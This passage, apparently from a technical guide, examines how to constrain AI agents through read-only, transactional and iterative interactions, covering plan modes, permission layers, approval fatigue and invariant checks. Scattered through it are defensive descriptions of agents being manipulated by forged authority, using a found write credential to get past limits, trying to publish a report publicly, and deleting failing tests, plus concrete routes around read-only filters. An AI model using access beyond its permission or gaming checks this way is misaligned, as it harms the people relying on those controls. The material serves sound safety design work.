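Customers' questions need only lookups, so they get a read-only interaction. The single refund suits a transactional interaction, because it changes several records that must agree and the agent can specify the whole change before making any of it. The backlog needs an iterative interaction, because the agent has to read each complaint before deciding what to do, and the first customer shouldn't have to wait for a reply until the agent reaches the 120th case.

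Filling in the table also shows the developers what they may need to change. None of the three tasks needs `hold_parcel`, so they can remove it. The entry for `close_complaint` is correct only if they first turn off the automatic email. `find_order` accepts any order number, so a customer could get information about a stranger's order unless the software limits the lookup to her own.

An inventory of tools leaves out one change the agent can make. The harness delivers the agent's final answer in the chat without a tool call, so even in a read-only interaction the agent can promise a customer something the shop doesn't offer.

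### The AWS scopes and their critics

Designers can also start from a published classification. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, introduced one in November 2025. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four scopes and illustrates each with a meeting scheduler:

| Scope | What the agent may do | Scheduler example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read along predefined paths after a person starts it | Searches calendars but cannot book |
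| 2. Prescribed agency | Prepare changes, each of which a person must approve | Proposes a time and waits for approval before sending invitations |
| 3. Supervised agency | Make changes without further approval once a person has started it | Books the best time itself |
| 4. Full agency | Start its own work and run with little oversight | Notices in meeting notes that people agreed to meet, then sends the invitation |

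The first scope is close to a read-only interaction, but its agent follows fixed paths, while the shop's agent can choose its own lookups. The others fit less well. A refund that software checks against the ledger and pays without human approval would fall in scope 3, as would the whole backlog run, even though a single checked refund can do far less damage. Scope 3's description also counts the agent's prompts as bounds, although a prompt is not an enforced restriction.

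Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, objects that a single scale merges whether an agent can change data with how independently it works. For example, a fraud detection agent might monitor payments around the clock and start its own investigations, but only be able to flag transactions for a person to review. It would belong in scope 1 based on what it can change, but in scope 4 based on how it starts work. Huang also rejects the name "No Agency", because a read-only agent still decides what to search for and could collect private data that nobody meant it to see.

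AWS's launch post did distinguish agency from autonomy. A summary of the post, AWS News' *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2025), defines agency as the actions a system is permitted to take and autonomy as its freedom to decide without human intervention. But the criticism still holds, because both rise together along the ladder, so a system that is high on one and low on the other has no place on it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight Institute, also treats autonomy as a design decision separate from an agent's capability.

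Huang's replacement is a grid with three levels of access (read-only, write-only and both) and three of independence. The fraud agent fits in this grid, but the grid doesn't separate reversible changes from irreversible ones, so an agent that tags complaints and one that sends payments can end up in the same cell. The inventory is more useful than either scheme for choosing an interaction type. AWS instead recommends its matrix for deciding how strict the controls outside the agent need to be.

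### A type too broad and a type too narrow

Once the backlog interaction works, a developer might save time by using it for customers' questions as well. Anyone who opened a chat would then reach an agent that can pay refunds. The developer might not notice the problem, because in ordinary use the agent would look up parcels and answer correctly. But someone might use a forged claim of authority, like those in Leong's tests, to persuade it to pay £50 repeatedly until it reached the £1,000 ceiling. The developer could have caught the mistake by comparing the interaction's tools with the task's footprint, which includes no refunds.

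The opposite mistake is to make the backlog read-only because that seems safest. The agent would draft 120 replies, and staff would have to copy each one into an email, pay any refund on the payment company's website and close the case. At three minutes each, that is six hours of work. Staff in a hurry might pay refunds in batches without opening the ledger, or give the agent the owner's login so it can finish the job. Either way, the payments would bypass the check on total refunds. Bhadane and colleagues call this governance bypass and exclude it from the failures their system can prevent.

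How often staff do this is unclear. In a scripted replay of 42 hand-written cases, Bhadane and colleagues compared their control layer with a version that never rechecked an approval. Their layer reduced the number of actions with harmful effects from 15 to 1 out of 23, but raised the number sent to a person from 5 to 14 out of 43. The replay involved no real staff, and the weak comparison exaggerates the benefit, but it illustrates how stricter control can create more work for people. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol report that developers of autonomous agents tend to treat confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes instead.

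The shop can look for workarounds by comparing the payment company's records with its refund ledger every week. A refund that appears only in the payment company's records probably went through the website. If that keeps happening, the developers should find out which task the staff were trying to finish and whether the task's interaction type allows it.

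## Read-only interactions and the step from plan to change

Most messages to the kitchenware shop are questions, so most of its agent's work belongs in a read-only interaction. Developers use "read-only" for restrictions of very different strength, from a sentence in the agent's instructions to a database that accepts no changes from anyone. Many of these interactions end with a change to make, such as issuing a refund the agent has found to be due. The restriction then depends on how the software moves from reading to writing.

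### Five places to enforce read-only

An instruction such as "answer questions but change nothing" is the weakest place to set a read-only limit, because the agent keeps all its write tools and the limit works only if the agent follows the instruction. In Lim and Neo's audits, agents with such an instruction sometimes changed files when the user had only asked questions.

A permission check at run time is stronger. The agent can still request a change, but the harness examines each call and refuses any that would write. This works well when the call is easy to interpret, as with `issue_refund`, and less well for a terminal command. The check also relies on a stored setting for the session's mode, which a bug or a careless keystroke can change.

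The designer can instead leave write tools off the agent's list. If the shop's agent has only `find_order`, `read_policy` and `track_parcel`, it has no listed tool for requesting a refund. The harness still has to reject calls to unlisted tools. A single general tool can also undo the restriction. For example, a tool that runs any database query the agent writes can change orders as well as find them.

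If an agent's credentials don't include write rights, the service that holds the data rejects any changes the agent attempts, so the limit doesn't depend on the harness. But the limit applies only to that account, and an agent that finds a credential with write rights, as the PocketOS agent did, can get around it.

The strongest option is storage that rejects all writes from the session, whichever tool or command attempts them. For files, this can be a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a program and anything it starts can access. For a database, it can be a session opened in read-only mode or a separate copy that accepts no changes. Some databases let the client switch a session back to read-write with a single statement, so a copy is safer if the agent writes its own queries. These measures don't protect other services or keep what the agent reads confidential.

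This order is only a rough guide, because each limit covers different routes to the same data. wal.sh's *CLI Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison on a personal website, includes a small test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On a Mac, the sandbox stopped a shell command from creating a file in the user's home folder, but the agent's own file-writing tool then created the same file. The sandbox covers only shell commands, while permission rules govern the file tools. On an operating system that the sandbox doesn't support, Claude Code by default runs commands without it and gives no warning.

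Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) divides the controls in Claude Code into four layers: instructions, permission rules, sandboxing, and isolation by the operating system. Soldani treats only instructions as advisory, and argues that confusing the layers is the most common cause of losing control of an agent. Someone judging a product described as read-only should therefore ask which layer blocks writes and which tools that layer covers.

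### A planner without write tools

OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal, has used two of these layers in turn. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, March 2026) explains why the first layer did not work well. The original version gave the agent four planning tools, including `enter_plan_mode`, which switched it into a restricted state, and `exit_plan_mode`, which was supposed to switch it back. Sometimes the agent failed to leave plan mode, and the system stayed read-only until a person intervened.

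Nothing unsafe happened in those cases, but users who get stuck in a restricted state have a reason to turn the restriction off. They got stuck because leaving that state depended on the model making the right call at the right time.

Bui replaced the switch with a subagent, a second agent that the main one starts for a single job. It works as follows:

1. The user types `/plan`, or the system detects from the wording of a request that the user wants a plan.
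2. The main agent starts a subagent called the Planner. The harness gives it a fresh context and a list of tools for reading files, searching code and listing directories.
3. The Planner explores the code and writes a plan with seven sections: the goal, the context, the files to modify, the new files to create, the steps, the ways to verify the result, and the risks.
4. The Planner returns the location of the plan, and the main agent shows the plan to the user.
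5. The user asks for a revision, which can start the Planner again, or approves the plan, and the main agent carries it out.

The Planner stays read-only until it finishes, so no one has to switch it out of that mode. It can also run at the same time as other subagents, and the main agent now has one planning tool to handle instead of four.

Bui writes that leaving write tools out of the Planner's list makes write attempts impossible. That holds only if the harness also rejects calls to unlisted tools. The Planner has to save its plan to a file in a scratch directory, so at least one write must remain possible. A designer copying this arrangement should treat the project's code as the protected state and confine the Planner's one write to the scratch directory.

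A larger limitation is that the main agent keeps its full set of tools throughout. The Planner cannot edit the code, but its restricted tool list doesn't prevent the main agent from editing before the user has approved anything. To prevent that, OpenDev relies on other defenses, including approval prompts, hooks and a list of dangerous command patterns. The shop could avoid the problem by having the harness start the read-only agent directly, with no fully equipped agent above it.

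The paper reports one developer's experience and does not present the change as an experiment, so it cannot show that every switchable plan mode gets stuck. Gemini CLI, another terminal agent, has tools with the same names, `enter_plan_mode` and `exit_plan_mode`, according to Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*. Such a mode is less likely to get stuck if the user can always exit it manually.

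### Plan modes in Snowflake, Claude Code and Codex

Three companies document plan modes in which the agent studies the project and proposes a plan before it changes anything. These modes look alike to a user, but how they are enforced differs considerably.

| Mode | What the software is documented to block | What depends on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake plan mode | File changes, commands that modify state, and SQL that writes, by a mechanism the documentation does not specify | Unclear |
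| Claude Code plan mode | File edits until the user approves the plan, except in some terminal sessions | By default, a second model decides which shell commands may run |
| Codex plan mode | No specific block on writes | Compliance with a prompt that forbids changes |
| Codex read-only sandbox | Writes, through the operating system | Nothing, unless a reviewing model handles requests for exceptions |

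*Agent mode and Plan mode*, from the data company Snowflake, lists specific actions that its coding agent, CoCo Desktop, can and cannot take in plan mode. The agent can run commands such as `ls` and `git status` and database queries that begin with SELECT, SHOW or DESCRIBE. It cannot install software, edit notebooks or run statements that change data. Users can see from these lists what to expect, but someone assessing the product would still have to find out whether a prompt, a command filter or a restricted database account enforces them.

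As of November 2026, Anthropic's *permission modes* states that Claude Code's plan mode blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made "bypass permissions" available. That setting turns off nearly all permission checks. In these sessions, neither a prompt nor a classifier reviews shell commands during planning, so plan mode does little more than instruct the agent not to make changes.

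In other sessions, Claude Code treats shell commands separately from edits. By default, a classifier (a second language model that judges each action) reviews the commands, and Claude Code runs those it approves without asking the user. If the user turns the classifier off, any command outside a built-in read-only set needs the user's approval. The default is more convenient, but if the classifier misjudges a command that changes a file, that command can run without the user's approval.

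OpenAI's Codex separates planning from read-only access. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, users can enter `/plan` to request a proposal before implementation, and `/permissions` to switch the session to read-only. The description of `/plan` doesn't mention any block on writing. Vaughan (2026), in a commentator's guide called *Plan Mode Mechanics*, explains that plan mode suppresses file changes through the prompt. That prompt, which appears in *plan prompt (#9975)*, a change to the open-source Codex code, includes the instruction that the model "must not perform **mutating** actions".

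The sandbox is the stronger control. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises switching to read-only mode to plan without making changes. In a folder under version control, Codex otherwise recommends a setting that lets the agent edit project files without asking. A user who types only `/plan` in such a folder may be relying on the prompt alone to prevent edits.

A second setting, approval, determines whether Codex can ask to go beyond the read-only sandbox. With approval on request, Codex can ask permission to edit a file or use the network. With approval set to "never", it can only read and cannot ask for more, which suits an automated job with nobody present to answer. Combining the read-only sandbox with "never" comes closest to making read-only a fixed type of interaction.

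### How reading can change things

An operation's name describes its usual purpose and may not cover all its effects. Designers often sort operations by name anyway, treating a query as a read and an update as a write.

A SELECT query, for example, normally retrieves data, but in some databases, including PostgreSQL, it can call a function that also writes. Suppose the shop's database has a function that returns the next unused voucher code and marks it as used. An agent could call it with SELECT, and a filter that checked only the first word of the query would allow it. A read-only account might not prevent this either, because some functions run with their creator's rights. A read-only copy of the database would reject the write.

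Shell commands have the same problem. Snowflake lists `find` and `git log` as read-only commands, and in ordinary use they are. But `find` deletes the files it locates when run with the `-delete` flag, and `git log` can save its output over an existing file. A harness that allows these commands therefore has to check their flags. OpenAI's strictest approval setting for commands requires approval for Git flags that redirect output or override configuration, since these can write a file or start another program.

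Running a project's tests is riskier still, because a test can run any code its author put in it. The Codex planning prompt permits actions that don't change files tracked by version control. A test that empties a database changes none of those files, so the rule doesn't protect everything the code can reach.

Web requests can also trigger actions. By convention, fetching a page should not change anything, but the site's owner decides what a request does. A link in an email may cancel a delivery or confirm a new address as soon as someone opens it. If `track_parcel` accepted any web address, a person could put such a link in a message and ask the agent to check it. The shop's developers can prevent this by having the tool accept only a tracking number and build the address itself.

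Codex reduces this risk by searching a stored index of web pages by default. OpenAI presents the index as a way to limit exposure to hostile text on live pages. An ordinary search also doesn't send a request to the site itself. If the user gives Codex full access, web search switches to live pages unless the user has configured it otherwise.

### How reading can disclose information

An agent can cause harm without changing any of the shop's records if it reveals what it has read. Its answer could contain another customer's address. It can also put private text into a search query or a web address, which sends that text to whoever runs the site. Snowflake's plan mode lets the agent read the user's code, search the web and fetch documentation, so this kind of leak may be possible even if the mode's limits on writing work perfectly.

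This can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next. If the attempt had succeeded, the company could have deleted the page, but anyone who had already read the report would still have known what it said.

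Limits on disclosure have to cover both what the agent can read and where it can send data. Limiting `find_order` to the customer's own orders keeps other customers' details out of the agent's context. The coding agent Codex turns off network access by default for the commands it runs. In Claude Code's sandbox, according to wal.sh, commands can read files across the whole machine unless the user denies access, and a proxy filters the sites they can reach.

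### Switching from reading to writing

If an agent can switch itself out of a read-only interaction, the restriction lasts only as long as the agent chooses. A person, or software that the agent cannot control, therefore has to decide when to switch. In Snowflake's product, the agent can propose to change modes, and the user accepts or declines the initial switch to planning. When the plan is ready, the user can click a Build button to begin the changes. If a user asks for work to be carried out during plan mode, the Codex prompt instructs the model to treat this as a request to plan the work. This guards against an accidental switch, but it again relies on an instruction.

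In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally switches the user from plan mode to another mode, but when a plan is awaiting approval, it also approves the plan. Anthropic tells users to press Esc first if they want to leave plan mode without approving.

The person approving a plan sees a description of future work. Snowflake's card shows an overview and a task list, and the plan typically has three to eight steps and names the most important files. This helps the reader judge whether the agent has understood the task, but it is less useful for judging a particular change, because the agent has not yet written the code or the database statement. A plan to "clean up old orders" could lead to the agent archiving ten records or deleting ten thousand.

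Approving a plan also gives the agent more access than the plan describes. Clicking Build returns Snowflake's agent to a mode with full access and adds the plan to its context. In Claude Code, approval moves the session from plan mode into a mode the user picks. One option lets the agent work under the classifier, and another keeps a prompt for each edit. If the session started with bypass permissions enabled, the option to proceed without reviewing each edit removes further prompts. Neither company's documentation describes a check that compares later changes with the approved plan, so the plan guides the agent but doesn't limit it.

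A plan could limit an agent's changes if software turned it into permissions. If a user approved a plan that listed three files to modify, the harness could make those files writable and keep the rest read-only. The agent would then have to ask before changing a fourth. This would make part of the approval enforceable, though the edits themselves could still be bad. It only works for the parts of a plan that software can read exactly, such as a file name, an order number or an amount. Another approach, covered with transactions below, is to compare the approved result with the actual one.

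### How often agents follow their own plans

The lack of enforcement would matter less if agents reliably followed their plans. In September, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The benchmark tasks were simulated household chores (ALFWorld), website use (Mind2Web and WebArena) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified).

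Each model worked in three ways. In the first, it acted one step at a time without declaring a plan. In the second, it wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in its context, much as Snowflake's agent does after someone clicks Build. In the third, it chose one of four kinds of plan, and software ran the matching procedure. One procedure carried out the steps of a predefined plan in order without replanning, and another split the task into subgoals and gave them to separate workers.

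A rule-based program then checked the runs from the second condition. It counted a plan as preserved only if the agent carried out every step the program could score, in the declared order. The agent could take any number of extra actions in between. The table gives the average share of plans preserved across three repetitions.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
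| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

In most runs outside WebArena, the agent skipped or reordered at least one step. The abstract's range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on software bugs. The WebArena figures are also uncertain, because the range in the paper's text, 65.6–69.1%, doesn't match the paper's table.

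Agents preserved longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek preserved 36.7% of plans with four or five steps, 21.4% of those with six or seven, and none of the few longer ones. Some decline is inevitable under such a strict rule. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step correctly, it would complete a five-step plan 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. Lower scores on longer plans therefore don't prove that agents become less faithful as they go.

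The measurement is noisy too. Oota and colleagues compared the program's verdicts on 100 ALFWorld runs with those of two people, using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each person, and only 0.35 between the two people. If trained people reading a transcript disagree this much, a busy user is unlikely to notice reliably when an agent has left its plan.

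For someone worried about unauthorized changes, the study's biggest limitation is that it allows extra actions. An agent would count as having preserved its plan if it followed all five steps and also deleted a database, but not if it sensibly skipped an unnecessary step. The study shows that a declared plan poorly predicts the steps an agent will take, but it doesn't measure how often agents make unapproved changes.

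Giving the model its plan as text also did little to improve its success rate. DeepSeek fixed 38.4% of the software bugs with no declared plan and 36.0% with one. When software controlled the procedure, the best kind of plan raised this to 44.2%. On ALFWorld, the corresponding rates were 44.0%, 48.0% and 91.8%. The last figure overstates the method's benefit, because the best procedure there tried several plans and chose the most promising result. A procedure based on subgoals still reached 84.0% without those extra attempts.

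Software that controls the sequence of steps doesn't control what the agent changes within each one. An agent could run a step called "update the order" at the right time and still alter the wrong order. The designer needs separate limits on the tools and records available during each step.

The quality of a plan was also a poor predictor of the result. On ALFWorld, another model scored each plan from 0 to 3, and the scores barely correlated with whether the agent completed the task (the strongest correlation was 0.18). A human reviewer might judge plans better than this model did, but an approver still should not treat a convincing plan as strong evidence that the agent will succeed.

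### What routine approval does to the check

A user can approve each action instead of a whole plan. This is more precise because the user sees the actual command, but it produces many more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reported that Anthropic's data from earlier in 2026 showed users approving 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic.

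A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless, because a careful reviewer will also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them are harmless. To find out whether a reviewer is checking requests carefully or approving them out of habit, someone has to slip in a request that the reviewer should refuse.

Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

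Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so combining the two would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%) and still let about one in ten through.

These numbers come from a company explaining why it was replacing manual approval with its classifier as the default. The testers also had no project or data of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than a developer at work. The drop over a session is more convincing than the exact rates, because it fits the common experience of clicking through repeated warnings.

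Approval fatigue also changes which restrictions remain in force. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point used bypass permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with bypass permissions on. That share may have fallen since August, when Anthropic began making the classifier the default. In its current documentation, Anthropic no longer states that plan mode blocks edits in terminal sessions that start with bypass on. Users who turned on bypass to avoid repeated prompts may not realize that they have also weakened plan mode.

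Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read a plan when it arrives at a natural pause and concerns work they care about. But the button for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning", and many users probably press it because they want a different design. The rejection rate therefore doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users would catch.

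A designer can make good use of a reviewer's attention by asking for approval rarely and making each request specific. When the shop's read-only agent finds that a customer is owed a refund, it can submit a proposal with the order number, the amount and the reason. The harness then ends the read-only interaction and opens a transactional one that can pay only that amount on that order. If the shop wants a person to approve large refunds, the request should use the ledger to show what the customer paid and what the shop has already refunded. Small refunds can go ahead once software has checked them against the ledger, so the staff have few enough requests to read each one.

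## Transactional interactions that check each change before it takes effect

Once the shop's read-only agent has proposed a refund, ordinary code decides whether the refund happens. A transactional interaction handles every change in the same order:

1. The agent observes the records it needs, such as the order and the refund ledger.
2. It proposes one change in a fixed format that names the operation, the record and the amount.
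3. Software works out the state that the change would produce and tests every invariant on it.
4. If every test passes, the software commits the new state. Otherwise the state stays as it was.
5. The software logs the proposal and the decision, with a reason for any rejection.

The model takes part only in the first two steps. Whether the code catches a bad proposal depends on what the checks test, which records they read and when they run.

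### Why the check has to see the whole state

Sterling gives a small example in which checking each agent separately fails. Two agents share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing, and each sees only its own part of the state. Either purchase fits the budget alone, but if both go ahead the total is

$45,000 + $60,000 = $105,000.

Database researchers call this write skew. Neither agent has made a mistake given what it could see, so a more capable model would not reliably prevent it.

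A single adjudicator that sees the whole budget and takes proposals one at a time prevents this. If A's proposal arrives first, the adjudicator computes a total of $45,000 and commits the purchase. It then computes a total of $105,000 for B's proposal and rejects it. If B's proposal arrives first, the adjudicator commits B's $60,000 purchase and rejects A's. Spending stays within the ceiling either way, but the order of arrival decides which purchase goes through, so a business that prefers one of them needs another rule. Two adjudicators with separate copies of the total would bring the problem back.

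The adjudicator needs only the records in the invariants' state footprints, not every record the company holds. Sterling's system for reporting security flaws has a rule much like the shop's rule on total refunds. It caps the number of reports that one software maintainer receives in a set period. The count covers all the flaws the organization has found, so the adjudicator checks it on behalf of agents that see only part of the work.

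### Agentic Redux and its two theorems

In Sterling's Agentic Redux architecture, each agent receives its slice of the state and returns a proposed action. A central component called the meta-agent adjudicates the proposal without using a language model. It computes the candidate state and checks it against the invariants in a fixed order. Each invariant returns pass, reject or escalate. The meta-agent stops at the first result other than a pass and either rejects the proposal or queues it for a person. If all the invariants pass, the candidate becomes the new state.

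The first theorem is that if the starting state s₀ satisfies every invariant, so does every reachable state, whatever the agents propose and in whatever order. The core of the proof is that each step either leaves the state sᵢ unchanged or replaces it with a candidate that has just passed every check. So if sᵢ satisfies the invariants, sᵢ₊₁ does too, and by induction so does every later state. Even a bug in the code that applies a change can't break the guarantee, because the checks run on the result.

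Under the second theorem, every decision adds exactly one entry to the log, nothing else adds any, and no later step alters an entry. When the meta-agent rejects or escalates a proposal, the entry records the invariant that failed. An auditor can therefore read every decision in order, including the refusals.

Both theorems take the invariants as given, and this is their most important assumption. If the shop's rule compared each refund only with the order's price, the software would enforce it perfectly and still overpay on the cracked kettle. Agentic Redux also checks its invariants against only the candidate state, not the action or the previous state, so to enforce a rule such as "a closed complaint stays closed", the designer has to store the complaint's history in the state.

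People can also override the checks. In Sterling's two working systems, a person who receives an escalated proposal may commit a change that breaks an invariant, so the guarantee holds only if each such decision preserves every invariant. The proofs also assume that everything else stops while the person decides, which suits a doctor's decision about a patient better than a shop with customers waiting.

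Neither theorem guarantees that the system gets any work done, since a system that rejected every proposal would satisfy both. The theorems also apply to a mathematical model, and real software has bugs, so Sterling advises builders to add a separate monitoring layer. He discloses that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix with the proofs, and that he caught errors in earlier versions. The main argument is simple enough for a reader to check, so the larger doubt is whether a given program matches the model.

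### Mnemosyne and its log of committed changes

In *Mnemosyne*, Chang and Geng (2026) apply the same approach to plans that have to change partway through. In their example, a father is due to land in Boston and collect Grandma on the way to Thanksgiving dinner. His flight is late, so a language model writes a new schedule. The schedule would pass a check of its format alone, but it uses the off-peak driving time for a trip that now falls in rush hour, and it leaves out Grandma's pickup.

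Mnemosyne tests each proposal against declared constraints, which are rules that code can evaluate. They cover such things as permitted status changes, dependencies between steps and outdated assumptions. When the software admits a proposal, it adds the change to a permanent log. It works out the current state by replaying the log without the changes that later entries have canceled or replaced. The software checks the next proposal against that state, so an agent can't build on a booking that someone has since canceled. If two proposals compete for the same thing, the software makes one wait or rejects it.

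An agent that has to fix a failing test could make the failure disappear by deleting the test, a problem that ordinary databases don't handle. One of Mnemosyne's constraints addresses this by keeping the evidence that prompted a repair in force until a check confirms that the repair has solved the problem.

Chang and Geng compared their system, Mnemosyne, with conventional safeguards in Temporal, an engine that companies use to run long workflows. They tested a valid repair and three harmful cases, which were an out-of-date plan, a repair that destroyed its own evidence and a cancellation that stranded a later step. Temporal, with checks on format, status and duplicates, committed all four. After they added Mnemosyne's admission check, only the valid repair went through. They chose the harmful cases to get past conventional checks, so the test shows which hazards the extra rules cover but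 doesn't measure how common those hazards are.

In a test with live language models, the software admitted 24 of 40 mid-task proposals. Chang and Geng count only four of the 16 rejections as explicit safety rejections. No invalid change got through, but a working gate guarantees that result, because "invalid" here means breaking a declared constraint. On a local database, the checks reduced throughput by 5.2–6.6%.

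Their proofs assume two things that a designer has to verify. First, every write to the log must go through the admission check. Chang and Geng tested this for their own code but did not prove it. Second, each proposal must declare everything it could conflict over. If two plans need the same car and neither lists it, both can commit.

*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence for information that agents pass to each other, so that one agent doesn't treat another's unchecked guess as fact. A value starts as proposed, becomes validated once it passes checks on its format and source contract, and becomes committed only when it meets a stated policy.

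### Checks that made an agent more successful

Restrictions can make an agent more useful, as Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They used the airline tasks in the benchmark τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer change or cancel a booking. The agent has a written policy to follow, but the tools don't enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

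Reddy and colleagues added four gates, short pieces of code that read the database before a change and either allow the change or reject it with a reason. They compared the rejections with the correct solution to each task.

| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations ruled out by fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 | 161 (100%) |
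| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent has not read in the session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Wrong charges for bags, or removal of bags against policy | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Across 50 tasks with five trials each, the gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new trials per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five trials on 26% of tasks instead of 8%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change on the other 24 tasks was small enough to be chance.

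The gain makes sense because a rejection leaves the booking intact and gives the agent a reason to try something else. In one task, the customer makes a false claim to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checks the booking itself, so the claim doesn't affect the result of the check. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, and those without them succeeded in at most 1 of 16.

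A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. This evidence is weaker because Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

In 40 of 42 cases, the baggage gate was wrong and blocked changes that the correct solution required. In one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five trials. With GPT-5.2, success rates fell on three tasks in which gates fired. The harness also allowed a call whenever a gate crashed. That avoids false rejections in a benchmark, but a shop should reject a refund if its check can't run.

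Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain, but their own removal test only modestly supports this. When they removed gates one at a time from a set of five, removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, while removing any other gate raised it by 3 to 6. The gates may overlap, but the overall gain is better established than each gate's share of it.

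Gates could improve little where the tools already enforced the rules. On eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The difference could be due to chance, though a bug in one gate did block some corrected requests.

These results refute the claim that restrictions always reduce usefulness, but they come from one domain, and the benchmark counts a forbidden change as a failure. If an airline judged its agent by how many customers got what they asked for, the same gates might look harmful. Reddy and colleagues also tested the gates on the tasks they had available while writing the gates, and did not try a more forceful prompt instead.

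### When the state changes between the check and the commit

A correct check can still lead to a bad change if the data changes between the check and the commit. Suppose software reads the ledger for order 4417 and finds that the shop can refund another £25. Before the software records the payment, a member of staff refunds £25 on the same order. The software then pays as well, and the shop has refunded £25 more than it should. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Agents leave more time for it to happen, because a model may spend minutes planning and a person may take hours to approve the plan.

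*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) studies a way to close the gap. When the software approves a proposal, it issues a single-use authorization for only that exact action under the conditions that justified it, such as who approved it and under which policy. Just before the change takes effect, the software reads those conditions again and refuses the change if the action or any relevant condition is different.

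Shu tested this on 10,302 tool calls from an agent security benchmark. After the calls were approved, a separate program changed the conditions, which made 4,403 calls invalid and left 5,899 valid.

| What the software compared at the commit | Invalid changes committed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it relied on the earlier check) | 4,403 (100%) |
| The action | 2,665 (60.5%) |
| The conditions | 1,719 (39.0%) |
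| Both | 0 |

Every version also committed all the valid changes. The zero result mainly confirms that the software works as designed, since the altered conditions were synthetic and of kinds it was built to detect. In a broader test suite written by other researchers, invalid effects got through in 25% of 2,560 attacks. Many of those attacks depended on facts the authorization left out, such as where a piece of data came from.

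A designer therefore has to decide which changes matter. The simplest rule is to refuse a proposal if its record has changed at all, usually by comparing version numbers. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that this blocks a lot of harmless work. In one example, an agent proposes to put a saved copy of some data into use. Either an audit update or a failed validation would raise the copy's version number from 17 to 18, but only the failed validation would make the copy unsafe to use.

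They tested 16 operations on PostgreSQL, a common database, with another program changing the data at the worst possible moment. The table compares three conditions that the database checked as part of the write.

| Condition for the write | Unsafe writes | Writes blocked after harmless changes | Safe completion across all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the database has changed | 0 | 100% | 29.0% |
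| The record's version has not changed | 0 | 80% | 38.1% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0 | 0% | 74.4% |

With a separate check just before the write, unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of cases, the same rate as with no check. The researchers forced these races to happen, so the figure doesn't estimate how often they occur in practice. But the result shows that moving a check closer to the write is not enough if another program can still act between the two.

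The version check also failed when it relied on a number supplied by the model. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different version number from the one it had seen, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version. When the harness kept the number itself, there were no unsafe writes. Testing the relevant facts avoids this problem, but someone has to list those facts. The test missed all five hazards that Zheng and colleagues placed outside the listed conditions.

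Software can't easily compile that list by watching what an agent reads. *CoAgent* (2026), a study of agents that share data, describes an earlier system that tried to reconstruct agents' reads from web traffic. On a set of coding tasks, it missed 74% of the reads.

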